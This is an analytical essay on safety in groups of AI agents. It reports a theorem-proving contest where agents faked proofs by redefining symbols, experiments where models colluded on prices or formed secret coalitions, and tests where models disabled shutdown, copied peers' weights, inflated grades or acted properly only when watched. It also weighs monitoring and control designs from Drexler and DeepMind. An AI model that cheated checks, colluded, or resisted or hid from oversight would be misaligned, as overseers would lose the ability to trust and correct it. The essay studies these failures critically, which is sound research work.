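The Next Web's headline figure of 14% understates how readily this model cheats, because most of the agents didn't know they could. Of the 38 that knew, 14 (37%) cheated and 24 objected. All of them had the same parameters, so copies of one model don't always make the same choice, although Anthropic's agents often did. Their personas, chance, and what each had seen so far were evidently enough to make them choose differently.

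Anderson argues that a group doesn't necessarily have the safety properties of its members. This run is a good example, because 86 of the 100 agents didn't cheat, yet 48% of the group's accepted results were false.

The trick spread mainly through the library. Agents went there to study good proofs, found fake ones, worked out how the fakes had passed and saved the method in their own notes. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) reports that others learned it from private messages. Much of the spread required no agreement to collude, because the system published each successful cheat to all 100 agents.

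### Why five agents changed their minds

One convert, prover-mu, at first took the threat of zero credit seriously, but after it saw fake proofs enter the library, it wrote that the threat "now appears to be a bluff". Prover-nu tried to beat the cheating agents "with math alone", but gave up when they kept claiming the problems it was working on. Prover-zeta recorded an "ethical dilemma" in its notes and then cheated faster as the problems ran out.

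The threat would have been a weak deterrent even if the organisers had enforced it, because an agent that fails to solve a problem gets no credit either. Let *h* be the chance that an honest attempt succeeds before another agent claims the problem, and *d* the chance that the checker catches a fake. Honest work then earns *h* credits on average and cheating earns 1 − *d*, so cheating pays whenever

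1 − *d* > *h*

With rivals claiming a problem every 48 seconds, *h* was close to zero, and only a nearly perfect checker would have made honesty pay. If an agent also lost *S* credits for each fake that the checker caught, cheating would earn

(1 − *d*) − *d* × *S*

With *h* at 5% and *d* at 50%, an agent would do better by being honest if *S* were more than 0.9, roughly the credit for one earlier proof. The deposits in Long's proposal for decentralised training work in the same way.

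The essay *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) makes the general argument with a story about fishing boats. The crews of a hundred boats hear a radio warning about whales, and 90 turn back. The other ten return with a full catch, so fewer crews are likely to turn back next time. Bariach and Law conclude that developers should work as hard on the conditions agents share as on the agents themselves.

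The converts fit this account, but most agents in their position don't. Of the 29 agents that knew about the trick and at first refused to use it, only five gave in, although cheating was rewarded more. This is fairly encouraging, but the pressure lasted less than half an hour, and many more might have given in during a job that went on for weeks.

### What the objectors did

After losing a difficult problem to a rival, Prover-beta investigated and found the redefined symbols in the library. It told three other agents that they had been "swindled", reported the flaw, and demanded that the organisers disqualify the cheats. It wrote in its research journal that it would stop proving theorems until the organisers restored the integrity of the contest.

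Prover-rho confirmed in a file of its own that the trick worked, but decided not to use it. It posted a warning on the public board, reported the method to the organisers and quit. Another agent, prover-phi, asked the organisers to take credit away from the agents that had cheated and reopen the problems.

Several agents also suggested that the checker look for redefined symbols in the code after Lean had parsed it, and use a separate environment to compare the theorem Lean had proved with the intended one. These fixes were better than forbidding a fifth command because they dealt with the meaning of the theorem. Some of the suggestions came from agents that had cheated, including prover-zeta.

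None of this saved any of the problems. Kumari explains that objectors could not remove a fake proof, block another agent, reopen a problem or impose a penalty. Only the organisers could, and they weren't reading the complaints. tbreak quotes the researchers as calling this "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity".

The first half of that verdict is well supported, but the second half, that these agents are already equipped to uphold rules, depends on why they objected. The cheating agents were taking credit from them. In the attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, the agents on the board all hoped to benefit, and the victim was an outside company. Agents may be quicker to protest when others cheat them than when others harm an outsider.

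Some agents may also have believed that the organisers were testing their honesty, which would have given them an extra reason to behave well. Prover-phi wrote that somebody had planted the unsolved problems "to test for exploitation and alignment". The Next Web calls this guess correct, but it also reports that the researchers set out to study collaboration, so the guess was probably wrong.

The difference between 24 whistleblowers at Google and none at OpenAI therefore shouldn't be attributed entirely to the feedback form, because the models, tasks and victims also differed. At least one of OpenAI's agents did refuse to join the attack.

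### Would a ban on communication have been safer?

Paglieri and colleagues argue that agents without legitimate channels will build secret ones. The Indian Express quotes their advice to provide "attractive, structured, auditable, and monitored communication channels" instead. The improvised channels at OpenAI support their prediction.

This experiment can't show whether a legitimate channel would keep agents from building secret ones, because all 100 agents had the same channels and none gained anything by hiding. The library published their fake proofs automatically, and no one punished the agents for them. If the organisers had penalised agents for what they posted there, the cheating agents would have had a reason to talk elsewhere. OpenAI's agents spent days disguising a cheat because they expected a strict scorer. Monitoring may therefore reveal the most when agents don't expect anyone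 to act on it.

The Next Web goes further and claims that cutting off communication would have removed only the audit, not the cheating. This is partly right, since Prover-theta discovered the trick without help. But isolation would probably have reduced the cheating, because the agents that copied the trick would have had to discover it for themselves. People could also still have audited the results afterwards by comparing each proved theorem with the original.

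As a middle course, the organisers could have kept each new proof out of the library until it passed a slower, stricter check. This would have closed the main route by which the trick spread, while leaving agents the board, the private messages and the feedback form. To compare these options properly, researchers would have to run the same problems with no channels, with delayed publication and with a monitored feedback form, and count the fake proofs and any secret channels in each case.

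An approved forum can also be dangerous when an agent can't trust the others on it. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* reports an experiment by the company AE Studio, in which coding agents had to repair a pricing service while keeping an access token secret. Agents on a forum had the solution but required newcomers to hand over the token and run an unknown program first. The token leaked in 15% of these runs and the agent ran the program in 24%, compared with 2% and 0% on ordinary forums. Even a monitor that read every message might have detected the leak too late to protect the token.

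AE Studio's results varied considerably between models. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every such request in 50 trials, while DeepSeek V4 Flash was among the models that leaked most. A Center for AI Safety benchmark shows similar differences in cheating, with rates of 78% for Grok, 75% for Gemini, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3 and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. The split between cheats and objectors in Google's experiment recurred in independent runs, according to The Next Web and tbreak. But every run used the same model, and a group of Claude or Grok agents might divide differently.

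### Getting agents to report, and people to listen

After the summer's incidents, AI safety researchers set up hotlines for agents that want to report wrongdoing. RBC-Ukraine's *"Гаряча лінія" для штучного інтелекту* describes two. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, set up one for agents that can only open web pages. The agent writes its report into the address of the page it requests, and the hotline's server reads it there. The other, agenthotline.ai, is for agents with full internet access, which can send a report with a single command.

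Clark says the agents on the German wiki got their messages out in much the same way. A company that lets its agents use the hotline would have to open a route out of its network, and would presumably limit it to that one address. Agents with no internet access would still need someone inside the company to report to.

Even when agents have a channel for reporting, they may not volunteer much. In AE Studio's experiment, only 8 of the 43 agents that gave away the token told their users without being asked, but all 43 admitted it when asked. Of the 117 cases in which agents ran the unknown program, they volunteered only 15 and admitted 109 when asked. These agents were confessing their own mistakes, not reporting someone else's, but the results suggest that organisers should regularly question their agents as well as wait for complaints.

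Someone then has to act quickly. Even OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for checking severe alerts would have been too long in Google's experiment, where the cheats finished in 27 minutes. A rule for a group this fast would have to require pausing the run before people investigate. A pause would do little harm in a mathematics contest, but it would do much more at a company whose agents serve customers, especially if agents often raised false alarms.

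In larger groups, auditing a channel depends on AI monitors, as the investigation of the Hugging Face attack did, and these monitors may not be neutral. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports experiments in which models protected their peers, although critics attribute the results partly to how the researchers designed the experiments.

RBC-Ukraine reports a different worry from Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University. He fears that training AI systems to watch one another constantly would create total automated surveillance, and he would prefer developers to teach them good forms of cooperation. His objection applies more to training that rewards agents for informing on others than to an optional feedback form for reporting problems.

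### Should agents be able to punish one another?

Paglieri and colleagues take their remedy from Elinor Ostrom, an economist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries without ruining them. They treat the library as a shared resource that fake proofs pollute. Communities that manage such resources well tend to have graduated sanctions (mild penalties for a first offence and harsher ones for repeat offenders) and to let members help make the rules.

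Graduated sanctions suit neighbours who deal with each other for years. The 14 cheats claimed an average of only 2.4 problems each, so a system that began with a warning would have spent much of its time on warnings. Removing the fake proofs and reopening the problems would have mattered more in such a short contest, because the cheats would have gained nothing and the honest agents would have had problems left to work on.

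Agents with the power to punish can also misuse it. AI Digest's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a game in which agents looked for saboteurs among themselves and voted on whom to exclude for the day. Technical problems had made GPT-5 unusually quiet, which the others found suspicious. DeepSeek-V3.2 then claimed to have found a hidden pattern in the blank spaces of a script GPT-5 had written. Every other agent joined it in voting to exclude GPT-5, which was innocent, so requiring more votes would not have helped.

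It would be safer to let any agent suspend a disputed proof but leave penalties to people or a stricter checker. A false complaint would then lose the proof's author only a little time, while a justified one would remove the fake from the library before many other agents had copied it. An agent could still disrupt rivals by disputing everything they submitted, so the organisers would need to limit disputes or penalise agents whose disputes failed.

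Paglieri and colleagues argue that better checking alone can't solve the problem, because agents will keep finding new flaws faster than people can repair them. That seems too pessimistic for formal mathematics, where software can compare the theorem an agent proved with the one it was asked to prove. The argument is more convincing for work such as market research or legal advice, where no program can settle whether a result is genuine. But other agents would also find it harder to tell fake work from honest work in those fields. Prover-rho could be sure of its accusation only because it could run the trick and see it pass the check.

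## Do AI systems side with one another? Experiments on price-fixing, secret coalitions and protecting peers

The whistleblowers in Google DeepMind's experiment were losing credit to the cheats. Sellers, by contrast, all stand to gain if none of them lowers its price. An agent might also treat another leniently without gaining anything itself. Researchers have tested for both kinds of behaviour, but in most of these experiments something other than collusion could explain at least part of the result.

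### Why sellers undercut each other, and why they may stop

Economists study price competition with the Bertrand game, in which sellers set their prices at the same moment and customers favour the cheaper ones. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, uses a version with four sellers whose products differ slightly and cost 1 to make. A monopolist that owned all four would charge 2.05. Sellers that each think only of the current round end up at 1.33. Lee's demand formula gives these profits per round for one seller:

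| Its own price | Rivals all charge 2.05 | Rivals all charge 1.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.05 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 1.50 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| 1.33 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

When the rivals charge 2.05, a seller that cuts its price from 2.05 to 1.50 takes customers from them, which raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 and lowers each rival's profit to 0.08. When the rivals charge 1.33, a seller charging 2.05 earns almost nothing. So in a single round, 2.05 is a bad choice whatever the others do. All four sellers reason this way and earn 0.08 each, although each would have earned 0.20 if they had all charged 2.05.

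Repetition changes the calculation because rivals can respond. Suppose that they answer a cut by charging 1.33 from then on. The seller that cut its price earns 0.34 once and 0.08 in every later round. After two rounds it is still slightly ahead, with 0.42 against 0.40, but after three it is behind, with 0.50 against 0.60. If *d* is the chance that the game goes on for another round, keeping the high price pays when

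0.20 / (1 − *d*) > 0.34 + 0.08 × *d* / (1 − *d*)

which holds if *d* is above about 0.54. The sellers don't have to promise each other anything. Economists call this tacit collusion: prices stay high because each seller expects the others to punish a cut. The threat unravels if everyone knows which round is the last, since nobody can punish a cut made then, and that removes the reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the start. Lee told the agents only that the number of rounds was unknown.

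### Anthropic's pricing game

Anthropic put three to eight agents into a Bertrand game in which all of them paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they started colluding almost immediately. In the first round one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the group had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. This is collusion on almost any definition, because the agents made a written agreement that would have raised prices for their customers.

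Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents. They still matched one another's prices to the penny, using a public board that listed everyone's prices. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but the evidence is much weaker, because sellers of identical goods who compete fiercely also end up with matching prices, only slightly above their costs. A matching price well above that level would suggest collusion. Anthropic doesn't report the matching price, what a competitive price would have been, the number of runs or the model.

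Copies of one model may also pick the same price simply because they reason alike, so identical prices are poor evidence of a common plan. In another of Anthropic's games, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents behaved identically even though it hurt them. Each player in this game gains by betraying the other, but both lose if both do it. The agents could talk beforehand, yet they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, which ruined their scores.

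### What keeps the price up

A better test is how sellers respond when a rival cuts its price. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) ran markets mostly with two sellers. They instructed each agent to maximise long-term profit, without mentioning retaliation, price wars or that the competitor was a computer. The agents could communicate only through their prices. As expected under tacit collusion, the agents quickly reached prices well above the competitive level and tended to answer a rival's low price with several rounds of low prices of their own, a response that gradually faded.

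Small changes to the agents' instructions had a large effect. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, and another mentioned that a lower price could sell more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first brought profits close to a monopolist's. Agents given the first version also wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues stopped a run, replaced an agent's latest reasoning with a passage from another run about avoiding price wars, and let the game continue. Prices came out substantially higher, which is unusually good evidence that the reasoning affected them, because nothing else had changed. In an August 2026 revision, they report that their results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than those they originally tested.

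Lee tested the rival explanation, that prices stay high because the sellers are copies of one model. The test used four cheap models, from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with their reasoning turned down to the minimum. They traded in eleven combinations, with 20 runs of 200 rounds for each. The measure of collusion was

Δ = (average profit − 0.08) / (0.20 − 0.08)

so that 0 means competitive profits and 1 means a monopolist's. An average profit of 0.14, for instance, gives 0.5. Markets with four copies of Claude reached 0.79, those with Gemini 0.72 and those with DeepSeek 0.24.

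Markets made up of GPT sellers captured none of the monopoly gain because the sellers priced too high, not because they competed. Their prices drifted above 2.05, where sellers lose money because so many customers stop buying. Someone who looked only at prices might have mistaken the four sellers' poor play for a very successful cartel.

Mixing different models in a market made no significant difference to prices on average. Only the market with one seller of each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market, so similarity between sellers may help a little to keep prices high. Which models took part mattered more. Gemini opened with the highest price, and mixed markets that included it were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models. Claude opened lower and cut its price when its rivals did.

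Lee's results also suggest that the threat of punishment only partly explains the high prices. In settled mixed markets, Gemini cut its own price in response to a new undercut only about one time in five. Its rivals could therefore charge a few cents less and take more of the customers, and Gemini earned less than Claude or DeepSeek. Economists call this price leadership. It makes blame hard to assign, because a law that punished whichever seller raised the price would hit one that gained comparatively little from it. As Lee notes, existing competition law generally requires an agreement, which these sellers never made.

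Prices may also stay high simply because sellers explore too little, which Lee notes was found in work on older pricing programs. A seller that never tries a lower price never learns that it would sell more. The language models in these experiments aren't told how customers respond to prices either, so some of them may be cautious rather than collusive. The low prices that followed a rival's price cut in Fish and colleagues' markets are harder to explain this way.

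### Secret coalitions inside a team

Members of a team are meant to cooperate, so their cooperation isn't suspicious in the way it is between rival sellers, but a few of them may work together at the expense of the rest. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with agents that schedule meetings, share out programming tasks or move patients and supplies between hospitals. The agents talk first and then choose their actions, and the software can calculate how good every possible combination of choices would have been.

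That makes it possible to measure collusion as regret, the gap between what the agents got and the best they could have got. Suppose that four agents divide up some tasks. The best division would earn the team 100 points and theirs earns 88, so the overall regret is 12. This doesn't yet reveal collusion, because a confused team would lose points as well. Nakamura and colleagues therefore also calculate how much more each agent could have earned by changing only its own choice. If the two suspected colluders could each have earned 1 point more, and the two outsiders 4 and 6, then

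coalition advantage = (4 + 6)/2 − (1 + 1)/2 = 4

A positive number means the outsiders did worse than the coalition. Separately, a language model reads the agents' messages and rates them from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen members of a team a private channel. The pair's instructions stayed the same and did not suggest using the channel against anyone. The researchers compared the team's results with and without the channel for 19 models. In a second version, they told the pair to maximise its joint reward.

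| Compared with having no private channel | Harmless instructions | Told to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose at all | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose messages scored at least one point higher for collusion | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The paper's abstract describes the first column as a tendency to collude in most models. But even if the private channel did nothing, the advantage would rise by chance in about half of the models, and in 11 or more of the 19 about one time in three. In the appendix's more careful analysis, which averages over all models, the messages scored 0.51 points higher, clearly more than chance. The coalition advantage rose by 0.31 points, but with a margin of error from −0.52 to +1.19, so the channel may not have raised it at all. One model, GPT-4.1-mini, showed a real gain in 50 paired runs. Nakamura and colleagues had picked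 it for the longer test because it had looked among the most suspicious, so they treat the result as exploratory.

A private channel thus reliably changed what the agents wrote, but it didn't reliably change their actions. Nakamura and colleagues use the term "collusion on paper" for cases where agents plan to collude but then often choose actions that don't favour the colluding agents. Incompetence may be one reason. Two Kimi K2 agents that had orders to collude and went first still didn't take the better choices open to them. Another possible reason is lack of power. In the simulated hospitals, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies usually got what they wanted, while coalitions of ordinary departments often failed.

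Even the rise in suspicious messages has an ordinary explanation. In one published example of a pair with harmless instructions, an agent suggests that they avoid taking the same task, as a good team member would. A score of 2 on the simplest rating scale already means coordination that could be normal, so a rise of half a point may reflect little more than two agents having an extra place to talk. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of additional communication. They could do so by giving other pairs an extra channel that the whole team can read.

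The rating model's scores are about as good as one person's. Three people read 36 of the conversations, and the model agreed with their consensus roughly as well as any one of them agreed with the other two. But on the most detailed scale, which asks about deception and manipulation, the three people agreed only moderately with one another. Across the models tested, what they said also had no clear relation to what they did. A supervisor who reads only the messages would raise alarms about plans that are never carried out, and might miss a pair that says little but acts for its own benefit.

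### Protecting another model from deletion

An agent can also favour another without any plan between them. Computer scientists at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested this with a fictional company in which one model had to grade another's work or look after the files that held the other's parameters. If the first model did its job faithfully, the company would shut the other one down. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026), a report for Fortune, describes the results for seven models, all of which sometimes protected the other model.

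They did so by raising the other model's marks, switching off the shutdown mechanism or copying its parameters to another server. Some also behaved properly only when they believed people were watching. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7% of trials when it had worked well with the other model before, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the parameters in up to 97%. These figures are among the highest and aren't typical. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly acted openly, refusing the task, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the other model deserved an appeal. The researchers' own summary, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, reports the same general result for an eighth model, Claude Opus 4.5.

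Refusing openly is much less dangerous than falsifying marks, because the person in charge finds out and can give the job to somebody else. But the model still won't do the checking its users wanted.

Kahn reports that Dawn Song, who led the research, says the instructions didn't mention protecting the other model. They also didn't stress how important the task was, which matters because Google DeepMind's researchers had found in March 2026 that models hardly ever schemed to save themselves once such emphasis was removed. But the models were given a record of how well they had worked with the model they had to judge, including a trust score out of ten. This record appeared in a file, a stored memory or, in some versions, the instructions themselves. Nobody ordered the models to be loyal, but a record of friendship next to a notice that the other model would be shut down suggests a story about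 loyalty, and a model trained on a great deal of fiction might act out that story.

The record of how the models had worked together can't fully explain the protection, because models also protected peers they had worked with badly, though less often. Song's team lists four possible causes but doesn't know which is right: role-play, imitation of the training text, an overly broad idea of harm, and a real preference for preserving other models.

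The LessWrong post *peer preservation in llms a replication and deep dive*, by an outside group, reports a repetition of the main tests on five of the models. In most scenarios, protection again increased with the quality of the past relationship, but the exact rates replicated less consistently. Those for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within ten percentage points of the originals, while some for Gemini 3 Flash, the source of the 99.7% figure, differed by more than twenty. The original researchers also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with their own unchanged software, possibly because Google had altered the model in the meantime.

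The group also replaced the threatened model with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad mark. The four models tested did not protect the AI significantly more or less than the human. This is strong evidence against the idea that AI systems feel loyalty to their own kind. They seem reluctant to harm any colleague, human or not, or to have learned that colleagues in stories protect one another. The behaviour was seldom an oversight, at least in Kimi K2.5. In 99% of the cases where it protected the other model, its written reasoning contained both an acknowledgement that this conflicted with the instructions and a justification.

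None of this is collusion by the definition used in these cases, because the threatened model takes no action for the other to coordinate with. But the effect on oversight can be just as bad. A company that has one model grade another wants to learn about failures, and a lenient grader hides them, whatever the reason. A monitor that looks for suspicious messages between agents would also miss this leniency, because the models don't need to exchange any messages.

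### Pressure from a crowd

The AE Studio experiment, in which a forum of agents offered help in return for a secret access token, tested whether a group can push an outsider into misconduct. HeadTopics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* reports that AE Studio ran the trials as part of an internal hackathon sponsored by a nonprofit, the AI Alignment Foundation. Nine models from six developers faced a forum of 24 other agents in 181 trials. Most of the leaked tokens came from DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3, two models whose parameters anyone can download.

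The higher rate of leaks than on ordinary forums may not be due to the size of the crowd, because the crowd also demanded the token in exchange for its help. A single agent with the solution might have got the token just as often by making the same demand. To measure the effect of numbers, AE Studio would have to repeat the demand with one agent, then five, then 24. The tested agents also needed the solution to finish their job, so giving in to strangers who asked for a bribe isn't the same as taking their side.

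The published numbers are also hard to reconcile. In 181 trials, rates of 15% and 24% would mean about 27 leaked tokens and 43 runs of the unknown program. Other press reports of the same experiment give 43 leaks and 117 runs, and one model alone reportedly had 50 trials. The larger counts may include other versions of the test. The account from HeadTopics, a news aggregator, doesn't include the full instructions or transcripts needed to resolve this. The main finding is plausible, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

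Emergence AI, a company that develops AI for businesses, ran eight simulations of how leading models handle cybersecurity threats. Angelo (2026), in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*, reports for Semafor that agents can easily team up to get around their restrictions. Eight runs can show that this is possible, but they are too few to estimate precisely how often it happens. Even if all eight had ended the same way, the true rate could be as low as about 69%, since at that rate all eight runs would still match about 5% of the time. If the runs used different models or settings, they provide even less evidence about any one of them. Emergence AI tested the agents itself, so an independent repetition would be more informative than further runs by the same company. So far, its result adds little to the much better documented case of OpenAI's agents.

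### Telling agreement, tacit matching and similarity apart

Three groups of sellers could all charge 19.99 for different reasons. The first group has discussed the price over a private channel. In the second, each seller keeps to the price because a cut would start a price war. The third consists of copies of one model that tends to choose prices ending in 99. Customers pay the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Closing the private channel might stop the first group, but it wouldn't stop the second, whose sellers only need to see each other's prices, or the third, whose sellers don't need to see them.

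| | What the agents respond to | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit agreement | Promises in their messages | Read the messages, then check whether the actions follow them |
| Tacit matching | The others' past actions and likely reactions | Force one agent to deviate and watch how the rest react |
| Similarity | Their own habits, which they happen to share | Hide the others' actions, or replace some agents with a different model |

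Current tests are best at detecting explicit agreements, if researchers can read every message. The price floors agents agreed on in Anthropic's experiment are a clear example. Nakamura and colleagues show that an agreement alone doesn't establish harm, because many agents that make a plan don't carry it out.

Separating tacit matching from similarity is harder, but possible in a simulation. In the first round, no seller has seen a rival's price, so any match must come from shared habits or instructions. In later rounds, researchers can stop the game, change one seller's price and see whether the others react. Fish and colleagues' evidence of retaliation and Lee's mixed markets both indicate that similarity isn't the main cause of high prices among language models. From what Anthropic has published, either cause could explain the penny-exact matching it reported. The two causes can also work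 together, because tacit collusion depends on predicting rivals, which is easier for a seller if they are copies of itself.

Outside the laboratory, researchers have to rely on natural experiments, such as one among German petrol stations that Assad and colleagues studied and Lee cites. In local markets with only two stations, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had. If the software had simply favoured high prices, a single adopter's margins should have risen too. The increase therefore depended on the two programs competing with each other, though the prices alone can't show whether each program had learned to avoid price cuts because the other would respond, or both had merely stopped trying to undercut.

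## Many limited systems as a safety design: from Drexler to Distributional AGI Safety

The pricing programs could keep prices high because they interacted repeatedly and had access to their rivals' prices. The designer of a group of AI systems can often remove such conditions. The researcher Eric Drexler has argued since 2019 that removing them is a route to safety. He proposes dividing hard work among specialised systems and having differing systems check one another, so that people could get reliable results from AI they don't trust.

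### Services instead of one mind

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed a model of advanced AI called Comprehensive AI Services, a growing collection of systems that each perform some task, including developing new systems. Together they could do whatever a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) could do, but none would need broad aims. Drexler objected to the usual picture of advanced AI as a single agent that pursues its own goals.

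Drexler's example is machine translation. Google trained its system on tens of millions of sentence pairs, and a better one might also draw on chemistry, history and mathematics. The extra knowledge would improve its translations without giving it any other task. But he warns that similar knowledge could be very dangerous in a company that AI ran purely for profit.

In a later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he divides a large project into four kinds of work:

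- **Proposing:** several models compete to produce plans and to criticise one another's.
- **Choosing:** people pick a plan, with advice from other systems that compete to find problems in it.
- **Executing:** specialised agents carry out the steps within a budget and a schedule.
- **Overseeing:** separate systems watch the work and report to people, who can change the plan.

A city builds a bridge in much the same way. Engineering firms submit rival designs, the council chooses one after an independent review, a contractor builds it, and an inspector who works for none of them examines the result. The council doesn't have to trust the contractor completely or know how to design a bridge.

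### What keeps the checkers from colluding

This arrangement fails if the critics help the proposers to deceive people. Drexler replies that collusion depends on circumstances, and that the designer controls most of them:

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | A design that makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems have to take part | Many have to take part | Several systems propose rival answers |
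| A partial conspiracy is enough | One defector can ruin it | Several critics examine each answer, and any of them can object |
| The systems have similar histories and goals | Their histories differ and their goals conflict | Proposers and critics have opposed tasks |
| Any system can contact any other | Messages pass through a few fixed channels | Each part hears only from the parts it needs |
| They meet repeatedly and see what the others do | Each acts once and sees little | The same unchanged model treats every question as new |
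| They all know these facts about their situation | They lack that shared knowledge | Training gives each system only what its task requires |

He adds that engineers have good reasons to choose the designs in the last column anyway, because rival proposals and independent critics improve the answers. This is true of systems that answer separate questions but less true of agents, which are useful largely because they remember what they have done and can work together for days.

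The attack on Hugging Face shows how these conditions depend on each other. Hundreds of agents took part, but almost all were copies of one model and could write to each other freely. Having many participants protects people only if a single objector can stop the plan. Neither the agent that refused to join the attack nor the 24 objectors in Google DeepMind's experiment could do that.

### Five checkers and a common blind spot

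Even honest checkers can fail together. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that five checkers each miss 10% of the faults in a piece of work. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss the same fault is

0.1⁵ = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. Now suppose that 20% of each checker's misses have a cause common to all five, such as an error in the text they all learned from. This cause hides 2% of all faults (20% of 10%) from every checker. The other misses rarely coincide, so the chance that all five miss a fault becomes

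0.02 + 0.98 × (0.08 / 0.98)⁵ ≈ 0.02

About 2% of faults now get through, 2,000 times as many as before. The same assumptions give these results for smaller groups:

| Checkers | Faults that all miss, if misses are independent | Faults that all miss, with a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.00% |

When checkers share a common cause of failure, adding more of the same kind after the third catches almost no additional faults. Halving the failures from that cause would halve the number of missed faults, so the money would be better spent on a different kind of check, such as a conventional program or a human specialist. The assumption of 20% may well be optimistic, because copies of one model made such similar errors in Anthropic's experiments.

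Similar arithmetic applies to collusion. If each of 20 checkers has an independent 10% chance of reporting a plot, the plot stays secret about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If the 20 are copies in the same situation and always make the same decision, it stays secret 90% of the time.

### The main replies

Drexler's critics doubt that people can stop systems much smarter than they are from cooperating. If 20 such systems would all gain from working together, they might find a way to do it that no human designer had thought of. They might not even need to exchange messages, because each could predict how the others would reason, then cooperate with those it expected to cooperate in return. Giving the systems opposed tasks would prevent this only if their goals were almost exact opposites. For example, two systems that each aimed to control everything would both prefer an even chance of getting control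 to the certainty of being switched off by people.

This reply addresses a broader claim than Drexler makes. He says only that designers can build some groups of AI systems that won't collude, so an example of a group that would collude doesn't refute him. A system that inferred that others like it existed would also have to expect critics and competitors unlike itself, any of which might expose its attempt to collude.

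Drexler is probably right that designers can make collusion difficult for today's models. Nakamura and colleagues found that agents often failed to carry out their plots, even with a private channel. Nobody can test the claim on systems that don't exist yet. Even if it is true, a company would need to know that its own arrangement was one of the safe ones, and his argument includes no test for that.

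Another objection is that dividing intelligence into services either loses what makes it powerful or leaves one service capable enough to pose the whole problem by itself. Drexler answers that his case against collusion doesn't assume limited intelligence. That is fair, but it means the protection comes from the checks, and limits on individual systems can't make up for checkers that resemble each other.

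The AI industry has not produced much of the variety Drexler hoped for. A few companies sell a few general models, and their customers turn these into specialists by adding instructions and tools. An "auditor" and an "accountant" made from the same model have different tasks but share its blind spots.

Honest checkers wouldn't solve the problem of goals that are hard to measure. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) describes a worry that AI services will be better at measurable goals, such as clicks or profits, than at vague ones, such as giving a website's users real value. The review says that Drexler doesn't discuss this worry specifically, though it fits his other concerns. Checkers also need a standard, and if that standard is clicks, five independent checkers will confirm that a misleading headline works.

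### A network that nobody designed

Drexler's checks depend on a designer who decides which systems take part and which of them can communicate. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a December 2025 paper from Google DeepMind by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, considers networks that grow without a designer. Tomašev and colleagues think artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task people routinely do, might first arise as a network of agents that each fall well short of it, much as a research institute can solve problems that no one member could. They call this patchwork AGI. Most safety research assumes instead that one developer will build AGI as a single system, which it can test before release.

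"Distributional AGI Safety" predicts that a network of AI agents will grow for economic reasons. A leading model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses would use cheaper, specialised agents, which would pass on work they couldn't do themselves. Shared message formats already let agents from different developers find and use each other. People could also be part of the network, doing narrow tasks for agents that set the goals. The network's abilities could also increase suddenly without any new model, if someone introduced an orchestrator that was better at assigning tasks to agents.

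They also pointed to gaps in the abilities of single models, most of which couldn't reliably complete software tasks that take a person three hours. This reason is now weaker because the best models have since gone well past three hours, according to METR, so a single system may become general before any network does. The economic argument would still apply, because cheaper agents could go on doing most of the work. But Kim and colleagues' tests showed that joining agents together doesn't automatically make them more capable.

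A network of agents with no owner and no clear boundary is much harder to test than a single model. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete but their individual members can't. They would also map which agents exchange messages and look for stable, closely connected clusters, which they call "intelligence cores". They think the change might be gradual, in which case observers would learn more from the trend than from any fixed threshold.

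Drexler sees dividing AI into many limited systems as a protection, while Tomašev and colleagues worry that it could let a dangerous ability develop unnoticed. Either can be right, depending on whether someone sets the rules for how the systems interact.

### Four layers of rules

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents do business in controlled markets with four layers of protection: market design, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation.

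**Market design.** Agents would work in a sandbox that connects to the open internet, financial systems and critical infrastructure only through guarded channels. Every agent, including those created by other agents, would have an identity linked to a legal owner. Before taking on risky work, an agent would put down a deposit, as in Long's plan for decentralised training, and would lose the money if an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently.

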